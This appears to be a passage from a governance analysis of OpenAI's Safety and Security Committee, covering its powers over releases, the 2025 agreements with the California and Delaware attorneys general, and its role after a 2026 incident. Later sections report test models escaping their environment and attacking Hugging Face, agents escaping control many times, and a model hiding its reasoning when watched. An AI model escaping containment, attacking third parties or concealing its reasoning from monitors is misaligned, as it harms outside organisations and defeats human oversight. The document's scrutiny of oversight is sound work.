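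The 90 days ended in late August. On September 15, the nonprofit's directors adopted the unanimous written consent that sets out the SSC's authority, and the next day OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, while Taylor, Altman and the technical staff were no longer listed as members.

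The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, suggests that the press focused on Altman's departure. The staff members' departure also mattered, because under Delaware law only a committee made up entirely of directors can exercise the board's power. As a director, Altman must have agreed to the written consent himself.

OpenAI did not define "independent". All four members also sat on the full board, so the word can only have meant independence from management. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who was a director when the board fired Altman.

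Most of the recommendations OpenAI adopted were about its practices and gave the committee no new powers. The company promised more staff for round-the-clock security operations, tighter limits on the flow of information inside the company and more independent testing of its models. It was also considering an industry center where AI companies could share intelligence about cyber threats.

Following another recommendation, OpenAI planned to combine its safety rules into a single framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", and the SSC would approve that framework. This could matter more than a power to delay individual releases, because staff apply launch criteria to every model, including those the directors never discuss. That depends on how strict the criteria are. If they leave the important judgments to management, the committee will have approved little more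 than a procedure.

OpenAI presented its o1 model as an example of the committee's work. The SSC had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. But OpenAI released the first version, o1-preview, on September 12, three days before the written consent. The advisory committee therefore did the review, apparently with Altman still a member, so the review is not evidence of how the new committee would use its power.

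### Who can delay a release

OpenAI wrote that the committee "will, along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This could mean that either the committee or the board can delay a release on its own, or that both must agree to delay it.

Suppose Larch AI, the invented company with a release planned for Friday, used the same sentence. Its four-member safety committee votes for a delay on Thursday, but the full board isn't due to meet until the following week. If the committee can act alone, its vote delays the release. Otherwise, the model goes out on Friday unless someone can get enough of the nine directors onto a call on Thursday night. A committee that needs the board's approval can do little more than OpenAI's could in May 2024, which was to advise the board and hope it acted in time.

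If delaying one of his own company's launches required the board's agreement, Altman would also have a vote, because he left the committee but stayed on the full board.

In ordinary English, having a power "along with" someone else normally means being able to use it without them, which slightly favors the view that the committee can act alone. OpenAI would also have had little reason to stress the committee's independence and authority if it could only request delays. Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay fits either interpretation, since a committee with the final word may still phrase its decisions as requests out of politeness.

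OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models, suggests, however, that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) cannot stop a launch by itself. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides. The SSC can review those decisions and require information from management, but the power to reverse them belongs to the Board. The framework does not mention an SSC power to stop a launch, as one would expect it to if the committee had one.

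| Document | Subject | Committee's role | Full board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 announcement | Safety and security decisions for "projects and operations" | Makes recommendations | Reviews the recommendations |
| Written consent, September 15, 2024 (quoted phrase only) | Safety and security processes and practices | "overseeing and reviewing" | Not in the quoted phrase |
| Announcement, September 16, 2024 | Model launches | Can delay a release "along with the full board" | Shares the authority to delay |
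| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Management's decisions about risk | Reviews decisions and requires information | May reverse a decision |

The framework is weaker evidence than it looks. A committee to which the board has delegated power acts with the board's authority, so the framework may use "the Board" loosely to include the committee. The framework is also a company policy and cannot take away a power that the directors granted by written consent. Reversing a decision also isn't quite the same as delaying a release, because the board might reverse a decision weeks after a launch, when customers already have the model.

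The September announcement probably means that the SSC can delay a release without first asking the board. But the board can very likely lift the delay, since a majority of the directors can ordinarily amend or revoke the written consent. The power is still useful because it gives the committee's members time and forces the other directors to overrule them in a vote that the minutes should record.

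The members would also need to agree among themselves, because under the default rules a delay needs three votes if all four attend.

### What counts as a major release

OpenAI said company leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for "major model releases", but it did not limit the committee's authority to delay "a release" to major ones. Read literally, this wording lets the committee delay other releases even though nobody is required to tell it about them.

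The announcement does not define "major". Management gives the briefings, so it presumably makes the initial decision about which releases qualify. Much could depend on that decision, since a manager could have argued in good faith that none of the 2022 events (ChatGPT, the test in India and the disputed GPT-4 enhancements) was a major model release. ChatGPT was a new way to use a type of model that OpenAI had already made available, and the company introduced it as a research preview. The test in India was Microsoft's, and the enhancements were changes to a model, not a separate model.

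The SSC has other ways to learn about a model. OpenAI promised it regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on how models behave after release, and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. The contact with staff is probably the most useful, since an employee who is worried about a launch can tell a director before management has decided that the launch is major. By April 2025 the Preparedness Framework also let the committee require information from management. This is closer to what Toner needed in 2022, but members still have to suspect that something is missing before they can ask for it.

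Any rule needs a threshold, since four part-time directors cannot carefully review every update. But the threshold would be safer if the committee set it, or if it were tied to something management can't easily reinterpret, such as a model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Another gap concerns models that OpenAI uses but has not released. The announcement gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" but authority to delay only "a release". As worded, that authority does not let the committee stop OpenAI's staff from using a new model for months before customers can.

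### What the written consent would settle

The written consent is the legal act that gave the committee its authority. OpenAI's announcement only describes that authority for the public, so the consent prevails if the two differ.

The best-known public source for the consent's text is the 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, which quotes it as giving the SSC the task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the organisation. At Larch AI, the authority to oversee and review would not be enough to stop a release. But the memorandum puts "including" before this phrase, so the consent presumably grants other powers too, and the authority to delay a release may be one of them.

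Not For Private Gain was still asking for the full consent in September 2026, which suggests that OpenAI had not published it by then. A copy could be among the exhibits from Musk v. Altman, many of which the publisher MTS has transcribed in a collection on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's office quoted the document, so it must have seen at least part of the text.

Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC may delay a release on its own, or whether "release" includes a limited test by a partner such as Microsoft. They also cannot tell whether members have a right to original test results or must accept management's summaries, or whether the directors changed the default rules on quorum and voting.

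The consent may also protect the members' seats, for instance by letting the board remove them only for a stated reason. If neither the consent nor the nonprofit's other governing documents protect the seats, a majority of the full board could replace a member who had voted for a delay, and Altman could take part in that vote.

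## OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California and Delaware attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI finished turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. The new company, OpenAI Group PBC, builds and releases the models, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is still part of the nonprofit, so the committee has no built-in authority over the PBC.

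The problem was smaller under the old structure, because the nonprofit controlled the commercial arm's management and could pass its committee's decisions down. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have ended that control. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the for-profit would have run the whole business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI changed course in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The terms they secured that October are the best public evidence of what the SSC can make the for-profit do.

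### Why the states had a say

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors if they misuse its assets, so state attorneys general do much of the enforcement. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, including those from other states.

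Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. In California, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI still needed to satisfy both attorneys general, who could have challenged the restructuring in court.

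California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Each state agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. Paragraphs 8 to 11 and 14 of the California memorandum matter most for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

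### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 covers how the for-profit's directors make decisions. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a PBC would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one. On safety and security issues, the certificate now requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

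Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI's investors a billion dollars. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to ignore the loss. The rule also protects the directors if a stockholder sues over the loss, because they were following the certificate.

The rule expressly covers "all actions and decisions" by SSC members in that role. This gives the committee some influence over what counts as a safety issue, because the for-profit's directors can hardly treat a matter as purely commercial once the SSC has made a decision about it.

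The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. A scholar of nonprofits writing for The Conversation noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and argued that this will make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. That criticism is partly right. The memorandum takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. But the rule only limits the reasons directors may use and does not specify how cautious they must be.

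A director can therefore vote for a risky release in good faith. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a passage in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the future is safer if many people have access to powerful AI. A director who believes that can favor an early launch without considering profit. A director might also argue that sales pay for the mission, which would bring revenue back into the decision.

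The nonprofit also has financial interests. It received about 26% of the for-profit's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. It asks the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Without them, it would be very hard to prove that a director had broken the rule.

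### What needs approval

Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC's powers under the written consent and requires the nonprofit and the for-profit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The right covers the for-profit's actions "relating to safety and security as described above".

"Effective" could mean that the right works in practice, or that it amounts to an approval right even though the contract calls it something else. The reference to current practice makes the meaning depend on how the SSC worked before October 2025, which outsiders could not see. If the committee could only delay launches then, OpenAI could argue that a contract giving the committee the same power complies. But Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified that the committee's requests for more data came "prior to final review", which suggests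 that releases normally waited for the committee to finish.

The words "as described above" refer to the SSC's task of overseeing safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. On a narrow reading, the for-profit needs approval only for its general procedures, such as its testing rules. On a broad reading, it needs approval for any particular action that affects safety.

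| Action by the for-profit | Argument that it needs approval | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its rules for testing dangerous capabilities | The rules are a safety process | Almost none |
| Releasing a major new model | This is deployment, and the SSC can halt releases | One release is not a "process" or "practice" |
| Letting staff use an unreleased model | Internal use is a form of deployment | The halt power mentions only "release" |
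| Testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model | Testing is part of development | Staff run tests constantly, and directors can't approve each one |
| Selling models to the military | The buyer's use could create security risks | A sale is a commercial decision |
| Cutting the safety team's budget | Fewer staff means weaker safety practices | Management sets budgets |

The narrow reading can't be quite right for releases, because the memorandum elsewhere allows the SSC to halt one. The rows on internal use and testing are harder to settle, and they matter a great deal. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without having been released. A sensible contract would let the SSC approve the conditions for such tests in advance and leave individual tests to staff.

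OpenAI's public documents do not settle the question. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that the for-profit's certificate of incorporation does not define "safety and security decisions". As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract. Not For Private Gain found that the company had revealed nothing about it, including whether it was still in force. Bonta's office should have a copy, along with any material amendments.

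OpenAI might have to disclose the contract if it offers shares to the public, because companies usually have to file important contracts with their prospectus. It confidentially filed its first draft paperwork for an offering in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it* (2026).

### Approving, halting and the Preparedness Framework

Paragraph 11 also authorizes the SSC to require "mitigation measures" up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system. If every release needs the SSC's approval, this power looks unnecessary, since the committee could withhold approval. The two powers make more sense together if the SSC approves the general rules and intervenes on particular models when those rules seem too weak. The power to halt a release could also be useful after approval, for instance if a serious test result arrives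 just before launch. Alternatively, the lawyers may have written down everything the committee already did without worrying about overlap. This is plausible because paragraph 11 provides that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority.

Paragraph 11 does not seem to cover training runs, since "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the most the SSC can order under it. The SSC's approval right covers development, so the committee might be able to stop training by refusing approval, if the contract treats a training run as a safety matter.

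The SSC can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds come mainly from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which management decides on safeguards and the board can reverse its decisions. Suppose a model scores just below the framework's threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, but two SSC members distrust the test. Under paragraph 11, the committee can still require more safeguards or stop the release if enough members vote to do so.

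The SSC's authority is less clear when a model fails the framework's tests. Nothing in the memorandum lets the committee waive the failure, because its right to withhold approval does not extend to excusing management from company policy. The committee might approve a change to the policy instead.

Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework did not mention that there were now two corporations or that the SSC could require mitigation. The contract should prevail over an internal policy, but staff who work from the framework daily may not know that the committee can overrule a passing result. It is also unclear which corporation's board the framework now means by "the Board".

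### The chair and the second outside director

Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair from serving on the for-profit's board and names Kolter as the first chair under the new structure. He may attend every meeting of that board and its committees as an observer, and he gets the information its directors regularly receive. He has no vote as an observer, but he can hear a launch date mentioned in a discussion of revenue before anyone has labeled it a safety question.

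Staying off the for-profit's board also protects the chair, Kolter, from its investors, who cannot remove him from the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders with two thirds of the votes can remove the for-profit's directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The other three members of the SSC, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both boards. Kolter's independence lets him get information and express his views, but it gives him no extra votes. Under Delaware's default rules, the other three could meet without him and approve a release by two votes to one.

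Paragraph 14 of the agreement requires at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors, but neither counted toward this requirement because they joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation later announced that it had chosen Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director. He will observe the for-profit's board without a vote.

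The California text calls for "one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. Under a strict reading, that could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the for-profit. An outside appointment seems at least as good for independence, so it would be odd for California to insist on the strict reading.

### How Delaware's terms compare

Delaware's terms are very similar. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" and lists the same mission-only rule, observer rights and power to halt releases even when the risk thresholds would allow them. It requires two directors, including the chair, who serve only on the nonprofit's board, the same number as California. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows that Delaware's full statement also includes the contractual approval right.

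Kolter, who already chaired the SSC, counts as one of the two independent directors the terms require. The other does not have to join the committee or know anything about AI safety, so OpenAI did more than it had to when it put Christiano on the SSC. Jennings described the second director as a bigger change than the terms require. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) also goes beyond the terms when it reports that OpenAI had to add two independent directors to the SSC, one of them a safety expert.

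The states also differ on notice. Under Delaware's summary, the attorney general gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", while California's memorandum specifically mentions material changes to the SSC's authority. Neither document sets a number of days for this notice, so OpenAI could apparently weaken its safety committee on shorter notice than it must give to move a headquarters. Paragraph 19 of the memorandum requires the nonprofit to give California at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of the state.

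### Who can enforce the terms

The memorandum is between the nonprofit and the California Attorney General, and neither can end it alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask a judge for an order or rely on other laws.

The for-profit is not a party to the memorandum, although the memorandum depends heavily on what the for-profit does. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit, which is supposed to oversee that business. This may have been ordinary corporate practice.

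Only the two corporations are parties to the approval contract. If the for-profit released a model without consent, the nonprofit could sue it for breach. But seven of the nonprofit's eight directors at the time of the restructuring also sat on the for-profit's board, and those seven could agree to weaken the contract on behalf of both corporations. Requiring both corporations to agree is therefore a weak safeguard, and the promise to show amendments to Bonta's office matters more. Whether the SSC could sue on its own depends on documents that OpenAI has not published.

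The attorneys general can also use charity law. As Not For Private Gain explains, they could in principle intervene if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release, because its members would be breaching their duties to the nonprofit's mission. A customer or employee would have to persuade one of the two offices to act.

Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she was "not shy" about filing a lawsuit, but Bonta was the one who sued, on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the memorandum. Both claims apply directly to the for-profit. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for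 each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The lawsuit also casts doubt on how well the memorandum keeps the state informed. Paragraph 18 provides for meetings between Bonta's office and senior staff of the for-profit at least quarterly, and for "timely information" about operations. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of its known incidents, even under subpoena. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

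### If the nonprofit gives up its controlling shares

The nonprofit controls the for-profit through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. Several commitments in the memorandum last only "so long as" the nonprofit holds those shares, and its board alone decides whether to give up the shares.

The SSC's approval right and halt power carry no such condition, so on the memorandum's wording they would survive. They would be much weaker in practice, because the nonprofit could no longer replace the for-profit's directors if the company ignored the committee. It would have to go to court over the contract, assuming the contract did not end along with the shares.

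The mission-only rule would also be easier to remove. It is in Article III of the for-profit's certificate, according to Not For Private Gain. The for-profit needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend that article only while the nonprofit holds Class N shares. After that, the for-profit's board and stockholders could amend it in the ordinary way.

California would probably get 21 days' notice, because the nonprofit must give that much before consenting to a change of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta could not veto the decision, but he could sue, and the nonprofit's directors would struggle to explain how giving up control served the mission.

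There is no sign that they plan to. The pressure would most likely come from a share offering, since some investors may dislike a safety committee that must ignore their interests. The article in Fortune urges regulators to pause or put conditions on the offering until OpenAI fully discloses such governance risks. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive the offering.

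### Whether the agreement strengthened oversight

Judgments of the agreement depend partly on what it is compared with. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control over the whole business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the new arrangement as largely consistent with the status quo. That seems about right for the SSC, because the memorandum mostly preserved powers the committee already had, although OpenAI must now give California and Delaware an explanation if it weakens them.

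Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, overstated his case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit's board had fired Altman in 2023, although he returned within days, and Kolter later testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. However, outsiders don't know which models were delayed or for how long.

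Critics mainly object that the two boards are nearly the same. The scholar in The Conversation found it hard to see how directors could oversee themselves. By September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also served on the for-profit's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* emphasizes that the nonprofit appoints all of the for-profit's directors and can replace them at any time. That is a strong formal power, but most of the nonprofit's directors would be voting to remove themselves or their colleagues.

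One advantage of overlap is that a director who sits on both boards sees the for-profit's papers without having to ask for them. This would have helped the directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. On safety matters, a director also has to put the mission first on both boards. The conflict arises earlier, when someone has to decide whether a profitable plan is a safety matter, because a director who has just approved the sales forecast may not be the best judge of that.

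The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, so that they understand their duties to each. The for-profit's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. Not For Private Gain also lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of them, D'Angelo, was on the SSC, so the committee's members look more independent than the board as a whole. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot service, Poe.

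The complaint about resources is harder to answer. After the deal, the SSC had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit can fix this under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, which requires the for-profit to provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board has the final say if they disagree.

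The nonprofit does not seem to have used that right for oversight. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit, though the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the for-profit "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not sum up his view of the SSC. Still, the description is odd because the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit, can halt the for-profit's releases.

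The attorneys general defended the agreement mostly by promising to monitor how OpenAI carried it out. Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye" on the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and Jennings said the terms required "primacy for safety and security". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the SSC. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition later asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, citing the coming share offering and new evidence from Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project.

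Bonta could answer part of the criticism without reopening the deal. His office is entitled to the approval contract, and publishing just the contract's definition of "safety and security" would show whether the SSC must approve the tests and internal uses that come before a release.

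## OpenAI's committee after the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), known mainly for its power over releases, also governs training, testing and internal deployment. The SSC probably has some formal authority over all three, but outsiders have seen little evidence of how it uses that authority.

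### A model that OpenAI did not plan to release

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". OpenAI did not intend to release that model to the public, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The SSC's power to halt releases, which the 2025 memorandum with California confirmed, therefore gave it no say over the model at any point.

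The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a joint letter from 15 states, describes the model as one that OpenAI "released" in July. If that were true, the SSC could have stopped the release. But the description conflicts with OpenAI's account and is probably a mistake.

The written consent of September 2024 gives the committee a better claim, because it covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". That plausibly includes training and testing, and less obviously internal use. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's work into research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment", so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the consent covers only what customers see. The 2026 term doesn't prove what the directors meant in 2024,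 though.

The committee could probably have required better monitoring of tests under the memorandum, since that is a milder step than halting a release. But authority over practices does not necessarily include authority to stop a particular test. Whether the committee could have ordered the tests to stop depends on the unpublished approval contract.

The milder power, which doesn't involve approving each test, might have been enough. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Directors could have asked at a routine meeting whether monitors run during risky tests, because that is a matter of standing practice.

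In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its Safety and Security Committee "performs oversight of major model releases". Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave the committee oversight of management's decisions about risk, which mostly concern the safeguards a model needs before deployment. But once a model under development reaches what OpenAI calls a Critical capability threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

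How OpenAI classified its models before the July tests could affect what the committee had to oversee. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Sam Altman about the incident, asked at what level OpenAI had classified the models, when, and who had decided. On September 2 he listed this among the questions OpenAI had not answered.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain points out that it largely covers models deployed externally, while the older Preparedness Framework also applies to internal deployment. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, so the company faces clearer penalties for failures after release than for failures like the July incident.

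### What "may be reviewed" leaves open

OpenAI's November 2026 statement requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. At each stage, the company decides whether its protections are good enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by" the SSC.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the committee authority to delay only "a release". OpenAI has now publicly connected the committee with decisions about training and internal use as well, but the word "may" leaves the committee's authority over those decisions unclear.

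"May" could mean that the SSC has permission to examine any determination it likes. It could also mean only that some determinations reach the SSC and others don't, and OpenAI hasn't promised which ones will. The sentence also doesn't specify who chooses. If managers do, the SSC sees only the determinations they think it should see.

Suppose staff at Larch AI, the invented company, decide on Monday that a test environment is secure enough for a powerful new model. If Larch's policy is that its safety committee "must review" such decisions in advance, the test has to wait. If the policy is that the committee "may review" them, staff can start the test that afternoon without breaking a rule, even if the committee doesn't hear about it until a month later, or ever.

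The "may" also applies to "overseen", so even the SSC's oversight sounds optional. That is weaker than the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which the SSC "provides oversight" of management's decisions, and much weaker than an approval right. Like the framework, the statement can't override the committee's contract or written consent, but employees who rely on it might reasonably conclude that they don't have to go to the committee.

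OpenAI had a sensible reason to avoid "must", since part-time directors can't review every test. But it could have named a few decisions that always go to the committee, such as the first test of any model that may have Critical capabilities, and left the rest to staff.

### What the committee knew and did

OpenAI had several warnings before July 10, when its agents began using Hugging Face credentials. An internal team noticed unauthorized behavior in late May but did not understand what it meant (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", Not For Private Gain reports. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

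Any of these moments would have been a good time to tell the SSC. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had played any role in these events or been told about the earlier failures.

Even with its known rights to information, the committee might not have learned of the problem. Its chair, Zico Kolter, receives the same information as the for-profit's board, but a warning that staff misread in May may never have reached that board. In 2024, OpenAI promised regular reports on current and future models, but these might not have covered a research model that the company did not plan to release.

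It would be unfair to blame the directors for missing something that the engineers closest to it also missed. It matters more whether the directors had asked for a report every time a model got out of its test environment, regardless of what staff thought of the event. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI later told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A regular count alone might have alarmed the committee, although it is unclear how many of these events OpenAI had recognized by July.

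The SSC's role after the incident is slightly clearer. In July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing what had happened "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Such oversight could range from hearing a monthly update to choosing the investigators and reading the logs.

One test of that oversight is how OpenAI treated METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that investigated part of the incident. Casar complained that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings in May. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms. If the SSC was overseeing the review, its members either accepted those limits or were not consulted about them.

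OpenAI and the two research groups published their findings on August 26. Not For Private Gain's September review covers the incident at length but cites no separate finding or decision by the committee.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run of that kind, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. The company had found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Judging by the roles in the Preparedness Framework, management probably ordered the pause and the committee was told about it, but this is a guess. The committee's approval would have mattered more when OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 than when it stopped.

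In its November statement, OpenAI gave both "pausing internal training" and "holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra" as examples of how it paces its work. It attributed these to "we" and did not mention the SSC in that sentence. Holding back a model is well within the SSC's power over releases, so members could have insisted on it. But Kolter testified about his two formal requests for delay in May, so neither can have concerned GPT-6.1 Astra unless he made it remarkably early.

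OpenAI also had a motive to publicize any intervention by the committee. Two days before the statement, California had sued the company for putting growth ahead of safety, and an example of directors stopping a launch would have been a useful reply. This is only weak evidence that the committee did not intervene, because companies often keep board decisions private even when publicity would help them.

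Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, while disclosing that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it was aware of being watched. The SSC exists to examine decisions like this one, a major launch six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July incident. Its members could have halted the launch but evidently did not use that power to keep the model off the market, though they may have demanded extra safeguards first.

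### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He stressed that these numbers were rough expressions of his beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

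Most of Christiano's worries concern what happens before a release. One is that companies will soon automate AI research, so that models used inside a lab help build much stronger ones within months. The other is that training agents to maximize reward may teach them to undermine human control. A committee that only approved launches would act too late to address either problem. Christiano described the SSC's role as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI", which is broad enough to cover both, and he listed slowing development among the things companies can do. His description has no legal force, but it suggests what he will press for.

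The memorandum requires the nonprofit to have, within one year, a second director who does not sit on the for-profit's board. Christiano appears to meet this condition several weeks before the deadline, since he is only an observer on the for-profit's board.

Christiano's observer seat lets a second SSC member observe the for-profit's board meetings without voting. The memorandum gives that right to the committee's chair, so OpenAI seems to have given Christiano his seat voluntarily. If so, the company could withdraw it without violating the memorandum, as long as he stayed off the for-profit's board.

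In his statement, Christiano does not say whether he would recuse himself from any decisions. The question is most likely to come up over METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a research group he founded. METR investigated the July incident and now has a further agreement with OpenAI. If the SSC had to settle a dispute about METR's access, Christiano might be its best-informed member but also the one with the most obvious connection to METR.

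If the four existing members stayed, his arrival also brings the committee to five, which makes it harder to block an approval but easier to halt a release. Under the default rules, a motion at a full meeting still needs three votes, but blocking an approval now takes three objectors instead of two. Kolter and Christiano therefore can't block a release if the three directors who sit on both boards vote for it. Halting a release also takes three votes, which can now come from any of five members instead of four.

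Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media in 2025 that she expected a safety expert on the committee to report any issues immediately. It isn't clear whether she meant that the expert should report to the other directors or to her office, which planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter. The difference could matter for Christiano, because a director who took confidential concerns directly to a regulator might face objections from the rest of the board.

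### The letter from three dismissed employees

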